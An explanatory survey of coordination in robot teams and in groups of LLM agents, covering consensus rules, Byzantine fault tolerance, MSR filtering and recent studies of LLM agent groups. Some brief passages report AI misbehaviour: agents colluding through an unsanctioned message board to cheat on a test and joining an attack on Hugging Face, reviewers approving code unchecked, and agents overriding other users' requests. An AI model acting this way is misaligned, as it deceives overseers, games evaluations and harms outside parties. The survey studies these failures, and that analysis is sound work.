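# Coordination and safety in robot teams and in groups of LLM agents

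## What counts as a multi-agent system, and what the robotics models assume

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents in which each can affect what the others do or know. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Robots in a warehouse and self-driving cars on a shared road both fit this definition. Engineers have studied such groups for decades. *An Overview of Recent Progress in the Study of Distributed Multi-agent Coordination* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2012) traces the work on groups of vehicles back to distributed computing, management science and statistical physics. Much of this work consists of proofs that a set of robots will agree on a meeting point, hold a formation or divide up a list of jobs. Newer agents that run on large language models (LLMs) now work in groups too, but those proofs were not written for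 them.

### Agents, groups and who is in charge

An LLM is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans, acts through the tools the software gives it, and observes the outcome before planning again. The report does not count a system without this loop as an agent. It counts each running copy of a model separately because each copy has its own context, meaning the text it is working from at that moment. For example, ten copies of one model working on the same codebase count as ten agents.

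*Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a warehouse example to clarify the field's vocabulary. Identical robots carry packages to a loading zone. A small package takes one robot to move, a medium one takes two and a large one takes three. If every robot picks a package at random, the fleet will still move many small ones, though two robots will sometimes head for the same package. If each robot instead broadcasts which package it means to fetch, its choice narrows the choices open to the rest. Karam and colleagues call this coupling of decisions coordination. The random fleet is uncoordinated, but it is still a multi-agent system because its robots can get in one another's way.

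The software counterpart is a team of coding agents with an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among subagents and combines their results. When a user asks for a new feature, the orchestrator might give the database change to one subagent, the user interface to another and the tests to a third. Even if these subagents never exchange a message, they affect one another through the files they share.

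Either group can run under centralised or decentralised control. Cao and colleagues describe centralised control as needing a central station powerful enough to direct the whole group. In the warehouse, this would be a server that assigns every package. Under decentralised control, each agent decides from its own and its neighbours' information, with no central planner. Cao and colleagues consider this approach more promising for vehicles because radios have short range and narrow bandwidth, batteries run down and fleets grow large, though it makes the organisation far more complex. A coding team with an orchestrator is centralised in how it divides the work, even though each subagent picks its own steps. Coding agents are decentralised if they take jobs from a shared list and none of them is in charge.

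### Guarantees, safety and liveness

A guarantee is a proved statement that a system will behave in a certain way as long as listed assumptions hold. A standard example in robotics concerns consensus, the agreement of all properly working agents on one value, which they reach by exchanging messages. Suppose each robot i stands at position xᵢ along a line and sets its velocity by the rule

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

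where aᵢⱼ is a positive weight if robot i receives robot j's position, and zero if it does not. In words, every robot heads for the weighted average of its neighbours' positions. Cao and colleagues give the condition under which this works: the communication network must have a directed spanning tree, which means that information from at least one robot can reach every other robot through some chain of links. Where links come and go as the robots move, the links pooled over stretches of time have to satisfy the condition. All the gaps xᵢ − xⱼ then shrink towards zero. If a wall cuts the fleet into two halves that cannot hear each other, the condition fails, and each half may gather at a point of its own.

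Guarantees come in two kinds, a distinction that computer scientists drew for programs that run side by side. A safety guarantee rules out something bad: no two robots ever collide, no subagent ever deletes the customer database. A liveness guarantee promises something good in the end: every package reaches the loading zone, the new feature eventually passes its tests. They fail in different ways. One collision on the record refutes a safety guarantee for good, whereas no finite record can refute a liveness guarantee, because the package might still arrive tomorrow. (Engineers often get round this with a deadline. "Every package arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a stopwatch can refute it.)

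Neither kind implies the other. A fleet that never leaves its chargers is safe but does no work. The consensus rule above guarantees that the robots will meet, but if x is a physical position, robots that follow the rule exactly will collide as they converge on one point, so something else has to keep them apart.

### Six assumptions

Most robotics guarantees, including the consensus result, make much the same assumptions: known dynamics, a fixed decision rule, messages with one defined meaning, one owner, a bounded number of faults, and an objective specified in advance. LLM agents satisfy some of these assumptions some of the time.

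Known dynamics means that an equation gives the effect of every command. In the simple rule above, the command is the robot's velocity. Real vehicles need longer equations to account for wheels that cannot slide sideways or bodies with mass. In *Multi-Agent Systems*, a survey of classical and LLM-based groups, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) write that classical work typically assumes "modelable systems and clear objectives" in order to prove stability. The assumption of known dynamics does not hold for LLM agents that act on codebases, mailboxes and the open web, since no equation gives the next state of the web after a click. When a language model directs physical machines, the assumption can still hold for the controller beneath the model. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which the model proposes a target pose and a dedicated motion controller works out the path.

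A robot with a fixed decision rule gives the same output for the same inputs, but an LLM agent samples its output from a probability distribution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists this among the three properties of LLM agents that break the assumptions of older coordination theory. Proofs can handle some kinds of randomness. Cao and colleagues review results for robots whose radio links fail at random, and the simplest robots still reach agreement with probability one exactly when the average network has a spanning tree. Those proofs rely on knowing what form the randomness takes. LLM agents don't meet that condition either, because nobody can write down the distribution of an agent's next action in a form that a proof could use. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also alter the agent's behaviour,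 as Reid and colleagues note.

In the consensus rule, xⱼ is a number in an agreed unit, so the receiver doesn't have to interpret it. LLM agents mostly write to one another in ordinary language. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the receiver can then count only on getting roughly the expected kind of message most of the time, and that meaning can drift over several rounds of exchange even when no single step contains an obvious error. A developer can force messages into a template with named fields, but the receiver still has to interpret a field that reads "login is nearly done". Ordinary language can also help agents avoid clashes that the designer of a fixed protocol didn't foresee. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts classic systems, which use explicit protocols and conventions, with LLM agents, which can infer from a conversation that they need to avoid a clash.

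Whether a group has one owner depends on who deploys it, not on the technology. Warehouse fleets usually have one. Karam and colleagues include non-adversarial intent in their definition of cooperation and leave deliberate sabotage out of their survey, which is reasonable for robots with the same operator. A coding team that works for a single user also meets this assumption, but the assumption fails when several people send their own agents to a shared resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four test environments with simulated users and everyday tasks, such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in them. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about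 other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. The comparison changes both the number of agents and the number of people each one serves, so divided ownership may not explain the whole loss.

Methods that tolerate broken members assume a limit on failures, say at most two robots in ten, and their proofs hold up to that limit. One can assume the same limit for ten LLM agents, but justifying it is harder. Reid and colleagues observe that when many agents run from a single specification, one flaw can appear in all of them at once. If a misleading comment in a shared file can fool one copy of a model, it can probably fool the other nine, which would far exceed the limit of two.

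Finally, a robotics engineer states the objective before the machines start, for example that the gaps go to zero or the packages reach the zone. An LLM agent typically receives a high-level goal in text and works out the steps itself, as *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes. Coding is closest to the robotic case because a program can check the output. Legal work is much further from it because a qualified person has to judge the result. Even in coding, the tests capture only part of what the user wanted, and agents misjudge when they have finished. Clement Pang, who develops Intent, a system for running large teams of coding agents, finds that models often stop early, according to Wroblewski's notes in *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026). Intent therefore keeps a graph of which tasks block which others and prompts the model when a finished task unblocks another.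 This addresses a liveness failure, in the sense used above, but without a proof that it works.

Researchers studied agents with private goals and private information long before LLMs existed, mainly through game theory. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies game theory's terms to the new systems, treating an agent's private information as a player's "type", messages as signals, and autonomy as each player maximising its own payoff. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, is the study of which rules would lead self-interested players to a good collective result. Some classical robots also learned their behaviour by trial and error, through multi-agent reinforcement learning, instead of following rules written by an engineer. Wang and colleagues report weak stability and poor interpretability in those systems too. Game theory relaxes the assumption of one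 owner, but it relies more heavily on the assumption of a known objective, because the analyst must be able to state each player's payoff.

### Three ways for a group to fail

Failures in groups of agents divide into three types, according to what the agents are after and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals, and it benefits none of the agents involved. For example, two robots might drive to the same small package, or two subagents might rewrite the same function in incompatible ways.

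Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ. For example, two users' agents share one computing budget, each takes as much as it can, and neither job finishes. In the technical sense, conflict covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one party and no worse for the others, whether or not the parties are hostile.

Collusion is cooperation that others have reason to forbid. Pricing agents for rival shops might settle on high prices at their customers' expense. In a coding team, a reviewing agent might approve another agent's code without properly checking it.

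Most of the robotics literature deals with the first type of failure because it assumes that all the robots have one owner. Robots with a common goal have no reason to conflict, and their operator wants them to cooperate as much as possible. Agents that serve different people can fail in all three ways, and so can a team with a single owner if one member has to check another.

### Groups of LLM agents in 2026

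Such groups remain uncommon in ordinary companies. Reid and colleagues talked to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents, and reported in August 2026 that designed coordination between agents was "rare". The sample was small (they thank ten people by name for these consultations). Firms have plenty of agents but have not connected them. Agents that work for different employees may meet by accident in a shared document or calendar. Customer-service systems sometimes have a router agent that passes a query to a specialist agent, but it sends the whole conversation too, and often only one agent is active at a time, so there is little room for misunderstanding. The exception is coding, where commercial tools start worker agents under an orchestrator and run them in parallel.

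AI laboratories work at a larger scale. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later, according to Virani (2026) in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* that the company also put thousands of agents on a medical question and had findings in 32 minutes. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* reports that a team of coding agents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines for the C programming language in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks.

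These figures measure size, which is a poor guide to coordination. Ten thousand agents that each try a different approach and report to one place need little coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Anthropic found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and result. They have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear ranking. In robotics terms, groups of LLM agents do best under something close to centralised control.

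Some LLM agents do work in groups of peers. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) is an outside observer's account of the AI Village, a public experiment that began with four agents and now has 27. The agents pursue common goals for eight hours a day through group chat, email and shared documents. Groups can also form without a designer. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face.

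## How robots and LLM agents reach agreement

Agents that work as peers, without an orchestrator, must agree on matters such as where to meet, how fast to move, or which of two diagnoses is right. Robotics has a simple rule for reaching agreement, with proofs of when it works and how quickly. Unless a developer gives LLM agents such a rule, they exchange messages until they agree or run out of time.

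### The consensus rule

Under the rule from the previous section, each robot moves its value towards its neighbours' values. One line of matrix algebra states it for the whole group:

dx/dt = −Lx

Here x is the list of all the robots' values, and L, the graph Laplacian, is a matrix that records which robots communicate with each other. Each diagonal entry of L is the number of neighbours one robot has. Every other entry is −1 if the two robots share a link and 0 if they don't. For three robots in a line, where the two end robots communicate only with the middle one, the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

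Real robots exchange messages in rounds. In each round, a robot adds up the gaps between its neighbours' values and its own, then moves by a fixed fraction of that sum, called the step size. Suppose the three robots are linked in a line, hold 0, 3 and 9, and use a step size of 0.25. The first robot moves a quarter of the way towards 3 and reaches 0.75. The middle robot has gaps of −3 and +6, so it rises by 0.75 to 3.75. The last robot drops from 9 to 7.5. A second round gives 1.5, 3.94 and 6.56, and after ten rounds the values are about 3.75, 4.00 and 4.25. They tend to 4, the average of the starting values, although the two end robots never receive each other's values. This happens because each link moves its two ends by equal and opposite amounts, so the total stays at 12 and the robots can only agree on 4.

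The eigenvalues of L determine how fast the robots reach agreement. For this line they are 0, 1 and 3. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to the pattern in which all the robots already agree, and each of the others belongs to a pattern of disagreement that shrinks without changing shape. The eigenvalue 3 belongs to disagreement between the middle robot and the two ends, and each round leaves 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 of it. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to disagreement between the two ends, and each round leaves 0.75 of it. This pattern shrinks more slowly because the ends communicate only through the middle robot. After a few rounds it is almost all that remains, so the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, determines the overall speed. If the network splits into two pieces, λ₂ is zero.

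A direct link between the two end robots would raise λ₂ from 1 to 3, and every gap would shrink to a quarter of its size in each round. The placement of links also affects how fast a group agrees. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray simulated 100 agents with 300 links in their 2007 overview of the theory, *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*. The group agreed about 22 times faster when some of the links ran between random, distant agents than when every agent talked only to its nearest neighbours.

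### Averages, delays and lost links

Agreeing on the average of the robots' starting values requires stricter conditions than agreeing on any common value. If links are two-way with equal weights in both directions, the network only needs to be connected. If links are one-way, every robot must be able to reach every other through a chain of links, and each robot must send out as much total weight as it receives. If the weights don't balance, the group agrees on a weighted average. In the extreme case, one robot takes no input from the others, and the whole group converges on its value. If two robots take no input and start with different values, the group can't reach agreement.

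Any step size below one divided by the largest number of neighbours any robot has is safe, which means below 0.5 in the example. At 0.7, the middle robot would overshoot by more in every round, and the robots' values would move further apart.

Late messages cause a similar overshoot. Suppose every message takes the same time to arrive, and each robot compares it with the value the robot itself held when the message was sent. The continuous rule then reaches the average if and only if the delay is shorter than π/(2λₙ), where λₙ is the largest eigenvalue of L. For the line of three robots, the limit is about 0.52 time units. For a hub linked to 99 other robots, λₙ is 100 and the limit is about 0.016. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore advise against networks with large hubs.

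If links fail and recover but the network stays connected and balanced at every moment, the group still reaches the average, at a speed no worse than the lowest λ₂ along the way. Losing a message in only one direction is more harmful. Suppose that in the first round of the example, the last robot receives the middle robot's message, but its own message to the middle robot is lost. The middle robot drops to 2.25 instead of rising to 3.75, and the total falls from 12 to 10.5. If no more messages are lost, the robots will agree on 3.5 instead of the correct average of 4, and they can't detect the error from their final values.

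Robots can also move to keep their network connected. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, describes drones that steer to reduce a penalty that grows without limit as λ₂ falls towards a set minimum. Each drone computes its share of the correction from local information and its neighbours' messages. Single links may break as long as the network stays connected. Earlier versions assumed that a drone could see in all directions. Bernard adapted the method to cameras with a limited field of view, and six simulated drones kept λ₂ above the minimum.

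### Formations and flocks

The same rule can hold robots apart in a fixed pattern. Each robot heads for the point at the right offset from each neighbour instead of for the neighbour itself:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ − rᵢⱼ)

where rᵢⱼ is the position that robot j should have relative to robot i. If the three robots at 0, 3 and 9 are to stand two units apart, they end up at 2, 4 and 6. Their average is still 4, and the offsets don't affect whether the group settles.

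Vehicles with mass and slow sensors are harder to control. Fax and Murray proved in 2004 that a controller stabilises a formation of identical vehicles if and only if it stabilises a single vehicle in a separate test for each eigenvalue of the Laplacian. In one simulated formation, giving a vehicle the relative position of one more neighbour shifted the eigenvalues and made the whole formation unstable.

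Flocking adds motion to consensus. In 1987 the computer animator Craig Reynolds produced lifelike flocks on screen with three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match the neighbours' velocity, and steer towards the neighbours' centre. Velocity matching is the consensus rule with x as velocity. Steering towards the centre resembles consensus on position, and would cause collisions without the rule to steer away from close neighbours. Each member responds only to those nearby, so the flock's network changes as its members move. A proof that the flock will reach a common velocity must therefore show or assume that the flock doesn't break up.

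### Groups of LLM agents that must settle on one number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave LLM agents a similar task with no reward attached to the outcome. The agents played in groups of 4, 8 or 16, and each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round each agent proposed a number with a short public justification, read everyone else's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

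The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, small open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With no hostile member present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model managed 67.4% and the smaller one 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. (The paper also gives 25 runs per configuration, which for twelve configurations would make 300 runs, so the exact total is unclear.)

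Most of the failures were losses of liveness, in which the agents ran out of rounds before agreeing. They could have agreed in one round by following a fixed convention, such as adopting the lowest number proposed. The prompt told them only to look at what most of the others were proposing, and at the start there is usually no majority to join. Suspicion also slowed the agents when the prompt warned that some of them might be Byzantine, meaning that they might behave in any way at all. Every agent was honest with or without this warning, but removing it raised the larger model's success rate from 59.1% to 75.4% and halved the number of rounds it needed.

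Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, got better but still uneven results with an easier version of the game, which dropped the voting and accepted any common number. Fifteen honest copies of a model with 3 billion parameters agreed in six to nine runs in each batch of ten. They agreed in all ten when software removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the list. This filter, which comes from classical consensus theory, leaves the model only a few central values to choose from, so the software accounts for much of the convergence.

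LLM agents do not simply average their opinions. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revise an opinion. Each model received a starting position on a claim, such as a 20% belief that goldfish have a three-second memory, and then a peer's position. Averaging would put the new value between the two. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updates fell outside that range, partly because the models' positions drift even without a peer's input. When the two positions were far apart, 5% to 24% of the updates moved away from the peer's position.

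This removes the basis of the classical proof, which relies on the range of opinions never growing. In real groups of twelve agents, the range grew in 6% to 26% of rounds. The average also shifted. In simulations of 10,000 agents built from these measurements, groups based on four of the eight models came to believe false claims. Dhayalkar also found that λ₂ explained almost nothing about where a group ended up. In the classical theory, λ₂ predicts how fast a group agrees, not what it agrees on, so a group of perfect averagers would give the same result. The finding therefore doesn't support Dhayalkar's conclusion that the shape of the network hardly matters.

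### Do stronger models agree more easily?

All of these agents were small models. The evidence, including the jump from 15.8% to 67.4% within one model family, suggests that larger models do better at plain agreement. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports a result by De Marzo, Castellano and García on groups that choose between two options, where β measures how strongly an agent is pulled towards the majority. A small majority grows into a consensus only if β is greater than 1, and β falls as the group gets larger. For Llama-3-70B, agreement broke down at about 50 agents. More capable models still agreed at around 1,000, the largest groups tested. Berdoz and colleagues' 41.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the strongest current models. Their finding that a group of willing, honest agents can stall without a way to break ties is more durable.

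A strong pull towards the majority can also lead a group to a flawed decision. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in records of LLM teams at work. Of the 2,677 records with a flawed group decision, 1,913 showed premature consensus, in which agents settled on an answer too early or followed the others without checking it.

### When the decisive facts are spread over the group

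Even perfect averaging can't pool every kind of knowledge. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of two agents checking a delivery. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. They will still get 50% however many times they exchange and average these estimates, but if they exchange the connector types, they will know whether the delivery matches the order. In the paper's tests of such cases, pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60, and sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

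In the 1980s, psychologists designed a harder test for human groups, called the hidden profile. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, and each member also holds a private fact. The group can identify the right option only by combining the private facts, but nobody knows that the others have different information. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on shared facts than on private ones, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

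In August 2026, Anthropic ran this test 400 times per model with groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Random choice would have scored 50%, so most of these groups still followed the shared evidence after discussion.

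An older and broader study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. In one task, agents choose where to evacuate a town. They all know that West City has hotels and supplies. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge on the way there, and only one other agent knows that a dam is about to release water.

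The agents could reason well enough once all the facts were shared. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% in free discussion and 92.6% when software made each agent disclose everything in its first message. A less strict procedure raised GPT-4.1's score to 80%. Over two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence and voted. Merely asking agents to share everything worked less well, with an accuracy of 46.7% in a separate trial on three tasks.

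The two studies had conflicting results on whether better models will fix the problem. Anthropic found that more intelligent models performed better in groups. Li and colleagues found that neither size nor solo accuracy reliably predicted group performance, and several versions of GPT-5 did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Anthropic's models are newer but come from a single company. Mythos 5 did well in groups without a special procedure, but the other models scored low despite being nearly perfect alone, so solo ability isn't enough.

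Hidden profiles are designed to mislead, so they may overstate the trouble teams have in ordinary work. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used material from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, without planting a wrong answer in the shared facts. Across eight models, dividing the decisive facts among a team still cut the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one agent. The success rate fell another 19.9 points when team members had to find those facts in longer documents.

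Some failures had mundane causes. In legal tasks, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3% of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 78.6% when the limit was 128. In finance tasks, a coordinator that asked narrow questions got only part of the information an agent had. Agents with nothing useful to contribute also lowered success rates. In one set of tax problems, some agents had source documents but none of the decisive facts, and the teams succeeded 21.2% of the time. When Park and colleagues deleted those agents' messages and reran the final decision, success rose to 68.9%.

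## Agreement when some members are faulty or hostile

Under the consensus rule, every robot acts on whatever its neighbours send, so a single robot that stops updating its own value can determine where the group settles. The three robots in the previous section started at 0, 3 and 9 and settled on 4. If a fault leaves the last robot stuck at 9, the other two keep moving towards it and reach about 8.94 and 8.96 after 50 rounds. If the stuck robot sent 500 instead, they would head for 500. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, note that one robot can choose the whole group's destination this way, which could be dangerous in a physical system. The neighbours can't tell whether the robot is broken or under an attacker's control, so fault-tolerance theory treats both cases as Byzantine and assumes the worst possible behaviour.

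### The limit for fully connected groups

Suppose a group has N members, B of them are Byzantine, and every member can message every other. The honest members can be sure of reaching agreement if and only if

N ≥ 3B + 1

A group needs at least four members to reach agreement when one is hostile, and at least seven when two are. Pease, Shostak and Lamport established this limit in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). Until then, engineers had generally assumed that a group of three computers could tolerate one faulty member.

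In 1982 the same researchers, Lamport, Shostak and Pease, explained the result with a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. The officers of an army surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander orders the lieutenants to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order.

Lecture notes from Imperial College London show why three officers can't reach agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant receives the commander's order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. If the other lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant should attack. But if the commander is the traitor and sent each lieutenant a different order, the first lieutenant receives the same messages. The first lieutenant can't tell these cases apart, so has to attack in both.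 When the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant is also loyal and follows the order to retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell one another what the commander ordered, and each follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal one still has two true copies of the order against one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report their orders truthfully, so they all see the same three orders and follow the same majority.

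The traitor's power comes from telling different members different things. Digital signatures reduce that power, because a lieutenant can't forge a signed order from the commander. With signatures, Pease and colleagues needed only 2B + 1 members.

### Discarding the extremes

To agree on a number, each member can sort all the values, including its own, discard the f highest and the f lowest, and average the rest, where f is the number of hostile members the designer wants the group to tolerate. This method dates from the 1980s and belongs to a family called mean-subsequence-reduced, or MSR.

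Suppose three honest robots hold 10, 11 and 12, a hostile one sends 50, and f is 1. The plain average is 20.75. With the filter, each robot discards 10 and 50 and moves to 11.5. The filter also removes an honest value because a hostile value could be either the highest or the lowest.

The hostile robot can do more harm by sending different values to different robots. A robot that receives 0 instead of 50 discards 0 and 12 and moves to 10.5. But no value the hostile robot sends can push an honest robot below 10.5 or above 11.5, so the gap between the honest robots shrinks from 2 to at most 1. By the same argument, the gap at least halves in every later round.

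The attack succeeds when only two robots are honest. If they hold 10 and 12, the hostile robot sends 10 to the first and 12 to the second. Each honest robot discards the highest and lowest of the three values and is left with the number it already had, so the two never agree.

A hostile value can pass the filter only if it lies within the range of the honest values. If there are at most f hostile values and one of them passes, the f values removed above it can't all be hostile, so at least one honest value is as high or higher. By the same reasoning, at least one honest value is as low or lower.

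### Robots that hear only their neighbours

Few robots can hear the whole group. LeBlanc and colleagues adapted the filter to robots that know only their neighbours' values. In their version, weighted MSR or W-MSR, each robot:

1. collects and sorts its neighbours' values;
2. discards the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F, and does the same with the lowest of those below;
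3. moves to a weighted average of its own value and whatever remains.

For example, if F = 1 and a robot at 10 receives the values 11, 12 and 50, it discards only the 50 and, with equal weights, moves to 11. Unlike the older filter, W-MSR never discards the robot's own value, which the robot knows has not been falsified.

As long as no robot has more than F hostile neighbours, the honest robots' values stay within the range of their own starting values in any network, but the robots may still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues give the example of eight robots in two groups of four, where each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to two in the other group. One group starts with one value and the other group with a different one. With F = 2, each robot discards the two values from the other group as extreme, so no robot ever changes its value, even though all eight are honest.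 This network is well connected by the usual measure, since an attacker would have to remove five robots to split it.

A network should be judged by whether enough outside information reaches individual robots. It is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. The network of eight robots is not 3-robust. If a robot has F + 1 outside neighbours whose values are all higher or all lower than its own, it can't discard all of those values, so it uses at least one.

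That robot might itself be hostile, so the exact condition is stricter. For any two non-overlapping groups, either every robot in one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 robots across the two groups must each have that many neighbours outside their own group. LeBlanc and colleagues call such a network (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. They proved that this condition is both necessary and sufficient if the network has at most F hostile robots and each hostile robot sends the same value to all its neighbours. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) verified the theorem with the proof assistant Coq, correcting an imprecision in its statement and filling in several missing steps.

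A fully connected group meets the condition if it has at least 2F + 1 members. Robots on a shared radio channel all receive the same messages, so a hostile robot can't send different messages to different robots, and an honest majority is enough.

LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes with starting values between 0 and 1, and made the best-connected node hostile. Under plain averaging, it pushed the others out of that range and kept them from agreeing. Under W-MSR, they agreed on a value within the range, and still did so, though more slowly, when about half of the one-way links failed in nine rounds out of ten. But the hostile node could still bring the group to any value between 0 and 1 by holding that value constant.

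Robots make and break links as they move, so their network can lose robustness. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies W-MSR to teams in which followers must adopt a leader's value. The followers exchange values at fixed intervals, and their controllers restrict their movements to keep the network robust. The guarantee covers up to F malicious robots in any neighbourhood, but it requires the network to maintain a stronger form of (2F + 1)-robustness at all times.

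Such dense links may be impossible in large teams, according to *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025). Checking a network for robustness is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. All the robots must use the same limit on the number of malicious members, and if that limit is wrong, the group may perform worse or fail to agree at all.

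### LLM agents with hostile members

Anand and Pappas added hostile copies of the model to the number game from the previous section. These tried to split the fifteen honest agents by proposing numbers near 0 or 50, the ends of the allowed range. By the classical limit, fifteen honest agents can cope with up to seven hostile ones, but the groups often failed with fewer. With two hostile agents, success rates ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the settings. Each setting had only ten runs, so these figures are rough. With six hostile agents, no run succeeded, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

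When software applied the MSR filter to the proposals before each agent saw them, agreement rose to about 100%. The filter can be set without knowing the exact number of hostile agents. When set to discard the six highest and six lowest values, it produced agreement in every run with two or four hostile agents. It helped little on a network with fewer links, because the agents mostly agreed without it.

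The filter also worked with more than seven hostile agents, where no method can guarantee success. Anand and Pappas explain that their hostile agents didn't know about the filter and pushed towards extreme values, which it removes. They warn that a cleverer attacker could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. Under the classical averaging rule, it is proven that such values could bias the result but not prevent agreement. The proof doesn't cover a language model, which may not average the values that remain.

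The task was easy because each hostile agent had to send the same number to everyone. All the honest agents therefore saw the same list, and they could have agreed immediately by following a fixed rule such as taking the middle value. But they had no such rule, and the classical theorem proves only that a suitable one exists.

Berdoz and colleagues also required hostile agents to send everyone the same message. They put one to four of them in a group with eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B, and even one made the success rate collapse. The groups usually failed by running out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid value. But the hostile agents had instructions to prevent agreement, with a missed deadline counted as a win, so this result doesn't show that LLM agents are hard to manipulate. An attacker who wanted the group to adopt a particular number would behave differently, and Berdoz and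 colleagues tested only one strategy.

Agents can also detect a bad source by comparing reports from different sources. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but the lies would eventually contradict the honest reports. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept its accuracy on routes near 85%, while Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew who was lying.

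More suspicion can make a group reject correct information. In the hidden-profile tests from the previous section, the group must believe one member's private fact over the apparent consensus. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical in general would fix their misplaced trust in faulty or hostile members but make them more likely to dismiss a lone member who is right. A rule that discards outliers has the same drawback. In the evacuation task, it would discard the only warning about the dam.

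### Answers that can't be sorted

Repair plans and legal arguments have no highest or lowest value, so MSR can't trim them. One solution is to score the answers and trim by score. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) have each agent rate its neighbours' answers and its own between 0 and 1. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-rated answers, but only those it rates below its own. It then rewrites its answer using the rest, and the process repeats. If the network is (F + 1)-robust, discarding answers never splits the group into isolated parts.

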